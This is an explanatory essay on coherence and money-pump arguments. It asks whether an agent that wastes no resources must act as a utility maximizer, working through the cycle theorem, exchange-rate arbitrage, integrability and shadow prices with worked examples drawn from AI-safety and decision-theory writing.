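# Coherence arguments based on resources: must an agent that wastes nothing act as a maximizer?

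## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Coherence arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how to choose, and concern what happens to an agent whose choices do not fit together. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, an animal or an AI system. *Coherence theorems*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety to newcomers, gives the general form of these arguments: either an observer can view the agent's beliefs or behavior as consistent in some way X, or the agent suffers some penalty Y. In one family of these arguments, the penalty is the loss of a resource, meaning a good such as money, energy or time that the agent can hold, spend and trade, and wants more of when all else is equal. The claim is that an agent that never gives up the resource for nothing must act as if it had consistent prices, or a utility function, over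 everything else. Critics deny that any theorem proves quite this, but the reasoning is easy to follow in a small case.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a pizza customer who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The customer is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays one penny to get pineapple instead. He then accepts a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. He now has the mushroom slice he began with and one penny less. Only one of his three preferences had to be strong enough for him to pay a penny, while the other two only had to be strong enough for him to accept a free swap.

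Here, preferring onion to pineapple just means taking the onion slice when offered both. Arbital calls this preferring "locally" because it concerns one choice at a time. Each of the customer's three choices is unobjectionable by itself, and he loses something only by making all three. A money pump is a series of trades that returns an agent to where it began but with less of the resource, and an agent willing to accept such a series is exploitable.

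A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent acts as if it were trying to make the number as large as possible. The pizza customer has no utility function over toppings, because his number for onion would have to be higher than his number for pineapple, which would have to be higher than his number for mushroom, which would have to be higher than his number for onion. Yudkowsky is careful not to overstate what follows from this. Any of the six strict orderings of three toppings would have saved the penny, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one over another. The function is an observer's description of what an agent does, so the agent doesn't need to have numbers in its head.

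Yudkowsky credits the idea to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who was running an AI company called Self-Aware Systems when he began to give talks on the subject. He paraphrases Omohundro roughly as saying that someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. In Omohundro's own talks, the agent drives itself. At the Singularity Summit in September 2007, Omohundro (2007) described it circling between Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley, and explained why he argued in terms of waste. The classical theory of rational choice started from axioms, a list of conditions that a rational agent supposedly accepts, but an AI system that had developed in some complicated way might not care about them. He thought it a much stronger argument that breaking the axioms wastes physical resources, and he named four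 that any activity uses up: space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work).

The mathematics he was recasting came from economics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the theory for known probabilities in 1944, and Leonard Savage in 1954 and Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963 extended it to cases where each agent has to form its own probabilities (Omohundro 2007, *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*). Omohundro thought the theory described people poorly but expected it to describe advanced AI well, since a system able to rewrite itself would look for its own money pumps and remove them. In a talk that MIRI published as *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky also used a circle of three cities, with Uber rides in place of taxis, to explain why an AI system needs a utility function.

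### Any behavior maximizes something

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this last step establishes much less than it seems to. He argued that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI, credits him with this argument in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*

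If an agent follows any rule that fixes its next action given everything that has happened to it so far, it maximizes some utility function. The function assigns 1 to every complete history in which the agent follows the rule at each step, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the rule gets 1 for certain, and an agent that departs from it even once gets 0. This works for a robot that does nothing but twitch. It also works for the pizza customer, who maximizes utility if the history in which he swaps three times and ends a penny short gets 1 and the history in which he keeps his slice and his penny gets 0. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, restates the argument as two premises, that any behavior maximizes some utility function and that not all behavior is goal-directed. It accepts that the argument is sound and objects only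 that Shah overlooks a further connection between coherence and goals.

Omohundro's wording has the same gap. He described a vulnerability as something that burns up resources with no benefit from the agent's own perspective, but almost anything could count as a benefit from that perspective. A driver who likes the drive between Berkeley and San Francisco, for example, loses nothing by going round again. In his 2007 Summit talk, Omohundro described a male bird that mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car for a rival. It flew at the reflection for hours and came back every day for a month. Omohundro called this a vulnerability in the bird's preferences because the bird was not producing more offspring, but he supplied that standard himself. If the bird wanted to attack every rival in sight, it was succeeding by its own standard.

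So the claim that an agent maximizes utility has no content until someone specifies what the utility is about. The resource version of the argument uses an answer from John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents. His method is to choose a resource and infer the agent's preferences from how it spends that resource. The agent prefers X to Y if it gives up some of the resource to get from Y to X. The question is then whether any utility function over the remaining outcomes, with more of the resource always counting as better, fits everything the agent did.

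In his example, also about pizza, somebody will pay to go from pepperoni to mushroom, from mushroom to anchovy, and from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose each change costs a dollar and he starts with anchovy and ten dollars. If a utility function over toppings and money describes him, then pepperoni with nine dollars must score higher than anchovy with ten, mushroom with eight higher than pepperoni with nine, and anchovy with seven higher than mushroom with eight. So anchovy with seven dollars must score higher than anchovy with ten. Wentworth concludes that either this person has no utility function over toppings (though he may have one over something odder, such as his history of topping changes), or more money is not better for him when the topping stays the same.

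An agent's behavior can refute that claim but can never refute Shah's construction. The claim requires an assumption that no theorem supplies, namely that the agent wants more of the chosen resource and does not care how it comes to spend it. Shah has accepted that coherence theorems constrain behavior once someone adds this assumption. He objects to leaving it unstated, so that a conclusion about AI seems to follow from axioms nobody would dispute. Wentworth argues for adding it because goods like money and energy help with a very wide range of goals, so a system that throws them away will probably not be very effective at anything. He describes this argument as intuitive, not mathematical. Not every good can serve as the resource; at the least, more of it must be better and amounts of it must add up.

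### A ranking, prices and expected utility

Writers often treat three different conclusions as one. The pizza cases support only the weakest, that the agent has a consistent ranking, meaning an order of the toppings such that it pays only to move up the order. Wentworth's utility function for toppings is this ranking, with each topping's position as its number.

A customer whose preferences contain no cycle can still lose money if his prices are inconsistent. Suppose he ranks onion pizza above pineapple and pineapple above mushroom. He values the step from mushroom to pineapple at one dollar, the step from pineapple to onion at one dollar, and the direct step from mushroom to onion at five, and he will trade in either direction at these prices. A trader charges him five dollars to swap a mushroom slice for an onion one, then pays him a dollar to go down to pineapple and another to go down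 to mushroom. He has his first slice back and is three dollars poorer, though he paid only to move up his ranking. To avoid such losses, his price for the direct step must equal the sum of his prices for the two smaller steps.

Yudkowsky gives an example that doesn't involve money. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, and finishes with five apples and one orange. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most two, so no exchange rate fits both. She could have kept her eight apples and one orange by not trading. Waste here means ending with less of something wanted, and no more of anything else, than another available course would have given. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no available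 alternative is better in one wanted respect without being worse in another. Alice's outcome is not Pareto-efficient, however much she likes oranges, provided she wants more apples rather than fewer.

Expected utility goes a step further, to outcomes the agent cannot be sure of. An expected utility maximizer acts as if it multiplied the utility of each possible outcome by a probability, added up the products, and chose the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky supposes that an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5, and offers a coin toss in exchange for one apple: an orange on heads, three plums on tails. With even chances the toss is worth half of 2 plus half of 1.5, or 1.75, against 1 for the apple. As he points out, the probabilities don't matter here, since either side of the coin brings something better than an apple. If tails brought only one plum, the toss would be worth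 taking exactly when the probability of heads was above one third. Arguments about bets are needed to settle what that probability is and whether Alice has to weigh the two sides by probabilities at all, because consistent prices for fruit settle neither.

The numbers carry different amounts of information in the three cases. If an agent has only a ranking, then 1, 2 and 3 describe it as well as 1, 2 and 100 do. If it has consistent prices in dollars, the gaps between the numbers show what it will pay, and the only change one can make is to add the same amount to all of them. For an expected utility maximizer, the relative sizes of the gaps show which gambles it will take, and one can add a constant to every number or multiply them all by a positive number without changing its choices.

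In his 2007 Summit talk, Omohundro said that circular preferences concern choices with known outcomes, and that roulette wheels (where the odds are known) and horse races (where they are not) need separate treatment and matter more. Short versions of the argument tend to drop this distinction. In ten minutes, a speaker has time to state the theorem about expected utility and give one example, the agent that drives in circles. That example supports only the conclusion that an agent's preferences should form a ranking, not that it should maximize expected utility.

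### Losing nothing and passing nothing up

The argument's premise also has a weaker and a stronger version. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) calls a system exploited if it loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its own values. To avoid exploitation, an agent only has to avoid such losses. A rock does this because it accepts no trades, so no money pump can work on it, including one that collects a penny for each lap round a circle of toppings.

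The rock does not take a free penny when someone offers it one. If we stipulate that pennies are good for the rock, it wastes every penny it could have had, because waste includes missed gains as well as losses. Avoiding waste in this full sense is a much stricter requirement, and something that does nothing will generally fail to meet it.

Dutch book arguments concern sets of bets that settle the bettor's result in advance. According to Arbital's summary, an agent whose odds do not behave like probabilities will either accept combinations of bets that bring a certain loss or reject combinations that bring a certain gain. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $1 if it lands tails. Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70%. This person will pay 60 cents for one ticket and 70 cents for the other, spending $1.30 on a certain dollar.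 Now suppose a cautious buyer will pay at most 40 cents for either ticket and decides on each offer separately. A seller offers him the heads ticket at 45 cents, then the tails ticket at the same price, and he declines both. Nobody can guarantee him a loss by selling him tickets, but he has turned down a certain dollar for 90 cents.

Whether the cautious buyer fails therefore depends on which premise the argument uses. If it forbids only losses, he passes, and his numbers can add up to 80%. He can be made to lose money if he has to sell at 40 cents as well as buy, because he would then sell both tickets for 80 cents and owe a dollar. But this replaces the missing premise with a rule that the agent must buy and sell at the same price, and a real agent can often refuse to do that.

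In a talk that November, Omohundro (2007) considered something close to this refusal. He noted that the theorem requires all outcomes to be comparable, and he thought the requirement reasonable because a system may have to choose between any two outcomes. That is true, and it rules out an agent that freezes, but the cautious buyer makes a choice each time by keeping his money.

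## When trading prices add up to a utility function

The cautious ticket buyer never loses money to a seller, but he turns down a certain gain. For agents that trade one outcome for another, with no chance involved, a short theorem separates taking losses from missing gains. If an agent never loses, its prices satisfy an inequality, and if it also takes the available gains, they satisfy an equation.

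An outcome is everything about the agent's situation except how much money it holds. Suppose that there are finitely many outcomes and that some series of trades leads from any outcome to any other. For each trade the agent may be offered, w(x, y) is the most it will pay to move from x to y. If w(x, y) is negative, someone has to pay the agent at least −w(x, y) before it will move. The agent decides on one offer at a time, accepts any price up to w(x, y) and refuses anything higher. The strongest assumption is that w(x, y) depends on x and y alone, so it stays the same whatever the agent has done before, however much money it holds and whatever offers it expects next.

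### The cycle theorem

This agent is exploitable exactly when w sums to a positive number round some loop of outcomes. A trader can lead the agent round such a loop and charge the full w at every step. The agent ends where it began with less money, and the trader can repeat the process. If no loop has a positive sum, a trader can't profit from leading the agent round a loop, because the agent never pays more than w for any step.

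The theorem is that no loop has a positive sum exactly when one can attach a number u(x) to each outcome such that, for every trade,

w(x, y) ≤ u(y) − u(x).

The number u is called a potential, as in physics, where the work needed to move something between two points is often the difference between two numbers, one for each point. The inequality means that the agent never pays more for a move than it gains in u.

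One half of the proof comes from adding up the inequality over all the steps of a loop. On the right-hand side, each outcome's number appears once with a plus sign, where the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, where it leaves. The right-hand side therefore sums to zero, so the sum of w is at most zero.

For the other half, suppose that no loop has a positive sum, and pick any outcome S as a starting point. Let u(y) be the most that a trader could collect by leading the agent from S to y by any route. This maximum exists because cutting a loop out of a route never lowers the total collected, so we only need to consider routes that visit no outcome twice, and there are finitely many of those. Now take any trade from x to y. The trader can lead the agent to x by the most profitable route and then make this trade, which brings in u(x) + w(x, y) in total. The most profitable route to y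 brings in at least as much, so u(y) ≥ u(x) + w(x, y), which is the same inequality as before.

Suppose an agent can trade only from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. It will pay up to 3 to move from A to B and up to 2 to move from B to C. If it will accept 4 to return to A, the prices around the loop sum to 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and it loses 1 each time around. No potential fits these prices, because C would have to be both at least 5 above A and at most 4 above A. If the agent instead requires 5 to return to A, the prices sum to zero. The only potential that fits, with A set at 0, then has B at 3 and C at 5.

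If the agent asks 7 to go from C back to A, the loop sums to −2 and no trader can drain the agent. Several potentials for A, B and C fit these prices, including (0, 3, 5) and (0, 4, 7). The agent will pay a total of 5 to get from A to C but wants 7 to go back, and a gap like this is a sign that several utility functions fit the agent.

The gap can also make the agent miss a gain. Suppose a trader charges 3.5 to move the agent from A to B and 2.5 to move it from B to C, and pays it 6.5 to move from C back to A. The full cycle would leave the agent where it began, with 0.5 more. But whichever option it holds, the agent refuses the next trade, because 3.5 and 2.5 are more than it will pay for the first two moves and 6.5 is less than it will accept for the third.

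The same thing can happen to any agent with a loop that sums to less than zero. A trader can make each step slightly worse than the agent's limit, so that it refuses them all, and still leave a profit for anyone who goes the whole way round. Suppose, then, that an agent is not exploitable and never refuses every step of a loop that would have paid it. All its loops must sum to exactly zero. The inequality then becomes an equation,

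w(x, y) = u(y) − u(x),

because both sides sum to zero round any loop, and that would be impossible if the left side were smaller at even one step. The potential is now unique, up to the constant that one can always add.

An agent needs exact prices to catch every free round trip, but exact prices are not enough. Suppose the agent that asks 5 for its return gets the same three offers. At C, it would accept 6.5 to return. But at A, it declines to move to B for 3.5, because that is 0.5 more than the move is worth to it, so it misses the free 0.5 just as the other agent did. To collect the money, it would have to know about all three offers and overpay by 0.5 twice to get 1.5 more than its asking price at the end. An agent that wastes nothing therefore has to plan ahead as well as have prices that add up.

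When every loop sums to zero, the total price of getting from one outcome to another doesn't depend on the route. Any two routes from x to y can be completed into loops by the same route back, and both loops sum to zero, so the two routes must have the same total price. The pizza customer broke this rule by valuing one direct step above the sum of two smaller ones, and the three dollars he lost are the sum of w around his loop.

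Path independence also makes the claim about the agent easy to test. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs. If the agent has a potential, an observer who knows its prices for moving from one outcome to each of the other nine can calculate its prices for the remaining 36 pairs and check whether it trades at them.

### Exchange rates

The theorem has a version for goods that trade directly for one another, without money. Suppose one unit of x buys r(x, y) units of y, and people can trade at the same rate in reverse. If the rates around a loop multiply to more than 1, a trader who goes around it ends up with more than he started with, and if they multiply to less than 1, he can profit by going the other way. So if nobody can profit, the rates around every loop must multiply to 1. The logarithms of the rates then sum to zero around every loop, which makes them the differences of a potential. Exponentiating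 this potential gives each good a price P, and one unit of x buys P(x)/P(y) units of y.

Alice broke this rule when she traded four apples for each orange and then traded an orange back for two apples. The rates around that loop multiply to one half, so she got back half the apples she traded away.

Ellerman (1990), in *An Arbitrage Interpretation of Classical Optimization*, calls the result the Cournot-Kirchhoff Arbitrage Theorem. The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published the condition for exchange rates in 1838, and the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff published the matching law for electric circuits in 1847. By Kirchhoff's law, the voltages round any closed circuit sum to zero, so an engineer can assign one potential to each point. If the exchange rates round some loop do not multiply to 1, the only list of prices that fits all the rates sets every price to zero. Ellerman interprets this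 to mean that every good is free, because a trader can use a profitable loop to get something for nothing.

A market of this kind has no counterpart to the agent that asked 7, because a trader can run any loop in either direction at the same rates. A loop that loses in one direction must gain in the other, so ruling out losses is enough to give the equation. The inequality matters for agents that buy at one price and sell at another.

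Consistency doesn't determine what the prices are. *Exchange Rates and the Matrix-Tree Theorem* (1994) proves that any network of currency rates without a profitable loop comes from a potential, but many different networks meet that condition. In that paper, once the cash flows between countries are fixed, the balance of payments allows only one consistent set of rates.

In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) checked the condition on exchange rates for seven currencies, taken from Yahoo! Finance on November 6, 2007. One pound bought 2.0875 dollars, one dollar bought 0.6869 euros, and one euro bought 0.6974 pounds. The product of these rates is 1.0000, and no other loop of three currencies yielded a profit either. The method recovers prices of 3.5691 for the pound and 1.7097 for the dollar, a ratio of 2.0876, close to the quoted rate of 2.0875.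 The table has only one rate for each pair of currencies, so it leaves out the spread between buying and selling that a dealer charges.

#### Separating the consistent part from the cyclic part

Most lists of prices are only partly consistent. Jiang and colleagues show how to split any list of pairwise comparisons into a part that comes from a potential, chosen as the least-squares fit to the data, and a purely cyclic remainder.

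Take the agent that paid 3 and 2 and then accepted 4 to return to its starting point, and suppose it will also trade in reverse at those prices. Its prices around the loop sum to 1, and the method spreads this evenly over the three trades. The consistent part has prices of 2⅔, 1⅔ and −4⅓, which come from the potential 0, 2⅔ and 4⅓. The cyclic part is ⅓ on each trade, which adds up to the 1 that the trader collects per lap. The potential is an observer's best guess at the agent's utilities, and the size of the cyclic part is a measure of how far to trust that guess.

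Jiang and colleagues tried this on viewers' ratings of six films on Netflix. The cyclic part made up 0.30 of the total, by squared size, when they compared films by how many viewers rated one above the other, and 0.77 when they used the average difference in stars. Most of the inconsistency was in one pair, *Witness* and *October Sky*, whose order changed with the method. Pooling many people's ratings, as here, can produce a cycle even when each person is consistent, because a majority may prefer a to b, a majority b to c, and a majority c to a. So the cyclic part need not be noise, and where it is large, Jiang and colleagues see no reason to think the ranking more informative than the cycles.

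They also warn against checking only loops of three. If every pair has a rate that holds in both directions, checking the triangles is enough, since any longer loop divides into triangles. If nobody has compared some of the pairs, it is not enough. One of their examples has an inconsistent loop of six items even though every triangle in the data is consistent.

With price gaps, even checking every pair and triangle of outcomes can miss a money pump. Suppose four outcomes form a ring, and an agent pays 1 for each clockwise step, asks 2 for each step back, and asks 10 to jump across the ring in either direction. Every loop of three outcomes includes a jump, so the agent must be paid at least 8 overall to complete one. It must also be paid to move to any other outcome and back. But four clockwise steps cost the agent 4 and return it to where it began.

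### Prices that vary with what the agent holds

So far each outcome has been a separate item on a list, but goods such as apples and oranges come in amounts. What an agent will pay for one more apple usually depends on how many apples and oranges it already has. Its marginal prices for each good at each combination of holdings form a vector field. The cost of getting from one combination to another is a line integral, the sum over many small steps of price times amount. Ellerman sets out the parallel with the theorem for loops. A vector field is the gradient of a potential exactly when its line integrals do not depend on the path, and exactly when they are zero round every closed path. In the economic case the potential is utility, and the gradient condition means that each marginal price is the rate at which utility rises as the agent gets more of that good.

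Suppose a man will pay $5 for an apple when he has no oranges, and a dollar less for each orange he holds. He will pay $5 for an orange however many apples he has, and he sells at the same prices as he buys. Starting with neither, he buys an apple for $5 and an orange for $5. He now values the apple at $4, so he sells it for that, then sells the orange for $5. He again has no fruit and is a dollar poorer.

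The inconsistency is that oranges lower the price he puts on apples, while apples do nothing to the price he puts on oranges. Suppose we correct this, so that each apple also takes a dollar off the price of an orange. He then pays 5 and 4 and gets back 4 and 5. With a apples and b oranges, his utility in dollars is 5a + 5b − ab, and the two marginal prices are its two rates of change. In general, one more orange has to change the price of an apple by exactly as much as one more apple changes the price of an orange:

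∂p(apple)/∂b = ∂p(orange)/∂a.

The difference between the two sides is the curl of the field. The loss from a small loop is the curl times the loop's area. In the man's first set of prices, the curl is 1 everywhere, so a loop one apple wide and one orange high costs him $1. Zero curl guarantees a potential as long as the set of possible holdings has no hole in it. A loop around a hole can lose money even if the curl is zero at every point. The loop of six items is the discrete version of this problem.

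### When prices depend on wealth

The theorem assumes that the agent's prices don't change as its money runs down. A rich person will generally pay more for the same thing than a poor one, which economists call a wealth effect. An agent with wealth effects has no potential in dollars, but wealth effects don't make it exploitable.

A man has $100 in town A and cares only about how much he can buy. Everything costs half as much in town B and a quarter as much in town C. He would pay up to $50 to move from A to B, since $50 in B buys what $100 buys in A. If he had $100 in B, he would pay up to $50 to move to C. He would pay up to $75 to move directly from A to C. The two $50 prices don't add up to the price of the direct move because each assumes he starts with $100. If he paid $50 to reach B, he would have $50 left and would pay at most $25 to go on to C.

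No trader can exploit this. Starting with $100 in A, he will pay $50 to reach B, and then only $25 of his remaining $50 to reach C. He asks $75 to go from C back to A, which returns him to his original $100. He ranks combinations of town and money consistently, with $100 in A, $50 in B and $25 in C ranked equally. But B is not better than A by any fixed number of dollars, because the difference is worth $50 to him when he has $100 and $500 when he has $1,000.

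For goods that come in amounts, the requirement of zero curl gives way to a weaker one. Buying an orange now changes the price of an apple in two ways, because the man has one more orange and also has less money. Writing m for money, the condition is

∂p(apple)/∂b − p(orange) × ∂p(apple)/∂m = ∂p(orange)/∂a − p(apple) × ∂p(orange)/∂m.

In words, buying and paying for an orange must change the agent's price for an apple by the same amount as buying and paying for an apple changes its price for an orange. If prices don't depend on how much money the agent has, the extra terms vanish and the condition is zero curl again. If the condition fails, some loop of small trades at prices the agent accepts leaves it with the same goods and less money. If it holds, the agent has a ranking of combinations of goods and money, but in general no utility in dollars for the goods alone. With only one good besides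 money, the condition always holds.

The Italian economist Giovanni Antonelli found a condition of this kind in 1886. Paul Samuelson worked on the problem in the twentieth century, and Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa later gave conditions on demand, meaning how much of each good a person buys at each set of prices and each income. Economists call this the problem of integrability. Besides the symmetry described above, the person's demand must also meet a second condition, which ensures that what he buys is the best he can afford and not the worst.

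An agent that no one can drain of resources through trades may have consistent prices at each level of wealth, but different prices at different levels. To get a utility function measured in the resource, we have to assume that having more or less of the resource doesn't change how much of it the agent will give for other things. That assumption is reasonable for trades that are small compared with what the agent owns, but doubtful for large ones.

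### When prices depend on the past or the future

An agent with circular preferences can also avoid exploitation by remembering its past trades. Suppose the pizza customer keeps his circular preferences but never returns to a topping he has already held unless he has at least as much money as when he held it. He pays his penny and makes the first free swap as before, but he refuses the last swap, from onion back to mushroom. Nobody can keep taking his money, although his choices between pairs of toppings still go round in a circle when he has no trading history. The theorem doesn't apply to him because his price for a swap depends on his history, so there is no w(x, y) to add up.

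In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and a stricter requirement, maximal opportunism, which concerns the gains an agent takes as well as the losses it avoids. They proved that behavior can satisfy both while meeting none of the standard consistency assumptions. They needed to add two further conditions to maximal opportunism to derive an ordering of the options. The same conditions also gave them the sure-thing principle, which says that if an agent would choose the same option whether or not an event happens, it should choose that option without knowing whether the event happens. On their account, much of what people usually attribute to the threat of a money pump depends on these extra conditions.

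According to a common summary of the subject, given in the online post *Money pumping*, people are vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that they depart from the axioms of expected utility, and other decision theories are bad for one's wealth. The first claim implies that anyone who follows the axioms is safe. The second requires the converse, that anyone who departs from them is vulnerable, which Cubitt and Sugden's result gives us a reason to reject.

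Philosophers have argued for some time about whether agents can escape money pumps by looking ahead or sticking to a plan. An agent with cyclic preferences might see where the trades are leading and decline to start, but *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) presents a pump designed to exploit such an agent too. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump but gives other versions that it doesn't defeat. He also argues that the problem with escaping by sticking to a plan becomes clear when the plan is described in detail. In his view, even agents that follow expected utility theory need foresight to avoid exploitation when the series of offers is infinite.

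The old objection to money pumps is that an agent can avoid the loss while keeping the irrational preferences that were supposed to cause it. Some philosophers responded with a pump that offers all the trades at once, so that the agent cannot back out later. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, argues that parallel objections apply to this version and that it is no improvement on the original.

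The resource argument doesn't depend on whether cyclic preferences are irrational, which is part of this dispute. It rests on the agent losing the resource. If an agent has cyclic preferences and a habit that keeps it from ever losing anything through them, a critic may still call it irrational, but not for wasting money. The theorem covers agents whose price for each pair of outcomes stays fixed, and it doesn't show that any given agent is like that.

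### A potential without a goal

The theorem also establishes nothing about goals. Wentworth points out that coherent utilities can occur without consequentialism, by which he roughly means the pursuit of outcomes. His example is a conservative vector field in physics. Gravity near the ground is one such field. The work needed to lift a stone from the floor to a shelf is the same by every route, and the work around any closed path is zero. The stone's potential energy corresponds to u, so the stone satisfies the equation even though it has no goals.

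Wentworth made the remark in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's views. One participant, who admitted to knowing little about conservative fields, was skeptical that they were a good example of coherent utilities. Another suggested that Wentworth was claiming only that the two cases have the same mathematical structure. If so, he is right, because the equivalence that Ellerman describes holds for forces as well as prices. But the doubt has some basis too, because w(x, y) was supposed to be the most that an agent will pay, and the stone makes no choices.

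A comment on the post *Consequentialists One Way Pattern Traps* makes a similar point about language models. Someone might find an energy function of a model's weights and internal activations that compactly describes how the model behaves. That function would reveal little about what the characters the model plays want, or how much they act like agents. A function can have the mathematical form of a utility function and predict a system's behavior well without showing what the system's goals are.

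Conversely, Wentworth also noted that a system that pursues outcomes may have prices that don't add up to a utility function, for instance because it has so many resources that it can reach its goal without using them efficiently.

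## When efficient spending implies consistent prices

An agent with limited resources can't spend the same money twice, and this alone can give it prices, even if nobody offers it a trade. The main example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is a hospital administrator named Robert. Yudkowsky took him from a 2000 psychology experiment, whose subjects read that Robert could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on the hospital's other needs. Most subjects got angry at Robert for even considering the question.

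Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a long list of options. A new dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves 3 lives, a liver for Johnny costs $1,000,000 and saves 1, and training nurses to insert central lines hygienically costs $10,000 and is expected to save 100. Robert doesn't care about money. He wants to save as many lives as possible and counts every life equally. Yudkowsky claims that Robert must then act as if he had put a consistent dollar value on a life.

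If Robert's choices implied inconsistent prices for a life, he could save more people by moving money around. Suppose ten more dialysis machines would cost the hospital $1,000,000 and save 30 lives. If Robert buys the liver and turns down the machines, he saves 29 fewer people than he could have with the same money. To avoid this, every option he accepts must cost less per life than every option he rejects. Any number in between is then a price that fits his choices. If he accepts everything below $500,000 a life and rejects everything above $600,000, with no options in the middle, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit equally well. Buying the liver instead of the machines misses a gain, but nobody exploits Robert, so the argument needs the stricter premise that the agent wastes nothing.

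### The shadow price

Robert has a price per life even though he doesn't value money, because each dollar he spends could have saved lives somewhere else. The shadow price of a limited resource is how much more of the goal one extra unit would make possible.

Suppose Robert has $5 million to divide between two wards, in any amounts he likes. The first ward saves 10√x lives if it gets x million dollars, and the second saves 20√y if it gets y million. Extra money then saves lives at a rate of 5/√x per million in the first ward and 10/√y per million in the second. If these rates differ, Robert can save more people by moving a little money to the ward with the higher rate. The rates are therefore equal at the best division, so y is four times x. The first ward gets $1 million and saves 10 lives, and the second gets $4 million and saves 40. In both wards, extra money saves lives at a rate of 5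 per million, or $200,000 per life.

The method of Lagrange multipliers gives the same answer. Instead of forbidding Robert to overspend, we charge him λ lives for every million he spends and let him maximize

10√x + 20√y − λ(x + y − 5).

He saves the most lives by spending on each ward until its rate falls to λ, and spending nothing on wards whose rate starts below λ. He spends exactly $5 million when λ = 5. This is also the shadow price, because the most lives he can save with a budget of $B million is √(500B), which rises by 5 lives per extra million at B = 5.

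If the budget were $20 million, the wards would get $4 million and $16 million, the rate would be 2.5 lives per million dollars, and Robert would pay up to $400,000 for a life. His price would double even though he cared about lives just as much as before. The price depends on his budget and options as well as his goal, so an observer can't use it to predict what he would do with a different budget. The price does imply that more money would help him, but whether an agent would therefore try to get more is a separate question.

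The multiplier also has this meaning only if Robert's options don't depend on how other people respond. *The Lagrange multiplier is not the shadow value of the limiting resource* proves that when several agents interact strategically, the multiplier no longer measures what an extra unit of the resource is worth to one of them.

Showing that consistent prices imply efficiency is much easier than showing the converse. Suppose Robert picks any λ and chooses the plan that maximizes lives saved minus λ times cost. No other plan can save more lives for the same money or less, because that plan would have scored higher. Everett (1963) pointed out in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* that this works for any set of options, and with several limited resources at once. So an agent with consistent prices gets the most it can for what it spends.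 The coherence argument needs the converse, that an agent that gets the most it can must have consistent prices, and this is not true for every set of options.

### Weighing several goods

Suppose Robert cares more about children than about old people. He moves $100,000 from a project that would save 8 old people to one that will save 2 children. He is no longer maximizing the number of lives saved, but his spending can still be wasteful. Suppose he also trades children for old people elsewhere, at a rate of 1 child for 2 old people. If he does this twice, he loses the 2 children he gained and saves only 4 old people in return. He has spent the same money, and four more old people have died with no more children saved.

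Alice made the same mistake with her fruit when she traded 8 apples and 1 orange down to 5 apples and 1 orange. At any positive price for apples, her final bundle is worth less than her first. Yudkowsky claims that the reverse also holds, so that if no relative values fit someone's choices, different choices would have given them more of some good and no less of any other.

The theorem behind this claim is that every Pareto-efficient option in a convex set maximizes some weighted sum in which no weight is negative and at least one is positive. A set is convex if it contains every intermediate mix of any two of its members. If Alice can have 8 apples or 8 oranges, for example, she can also have 4 of each. A weighted sum scores an option by multiplying the amount of each good by a fixed weight, which acts as its price, and adding the results. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing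 Pareto Optima*, describe the theorem as well known and credit it to a standard economics textbook.

To prove it, take an efficient option x, and let D be the set of all bundles, available or not, with strictly more of every good than x. D is convex, and it contains none of the options because x is efficient. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface (a line for two goods, a plane for three) separates any two convex sets that don't overlap. So there are prices, one weight per good and not all zero, and a number c such that the weighted sum is at most c for every option and at least c for every bundle in D.

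None of the weights can be negative. If apples had a negative weight, we could take a bundle in D and add apples until its weighted sum fell below c, but the bundle would still be in D. The weighted sum of x is at most c because x is an option, and at least c because D contains bundles as close to x as we like. So it is exactly c, and no option has a higher weighted sum.

Suppose an orchard can give Alice any amounts of apples a and oranges o as long as a² + o² is at most 100. If she chooses 6 apples and 8 oranges, her choice maximizes 6a + 8o, so she acts as if an orange were worth 1⅓ apples. If she chooses 8 apples and 6 oranges instead, she acts as if an apple were worth 1⅓ oranges. Both choices are efficient, and by the theorem, each has prices that fit it.

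We learn very little about Alice from this alone, because we worked out the prices from the choice they are supposed to explain. We learn more from the theorem when she makes several choices and cares only about the totals. If she picks 6 apples and 8 oranges one year and 8 apples and 6 oranges the next, she gets 14 of each. If she had picked about 7.07 of each in both years, she would have had about 14.14 of each. Her prices changed between the two years, so she got less of both fruits than she could have.

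In general, the totals she could reach over the two years also form a convex set, so an efficient total scores highest under some set of weights. Her choice in each year must score highest under those same weights, because a higher-scoring choice in either year would have raised the total score. If she is efficient, an observer can therefore use her first year's choice to predict her second. But this depends on her not caring when she gets the fruit. If an apple this year and an apple next year are different goods to her, she can change her prices every year without wasting anything.

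### Weights of zero

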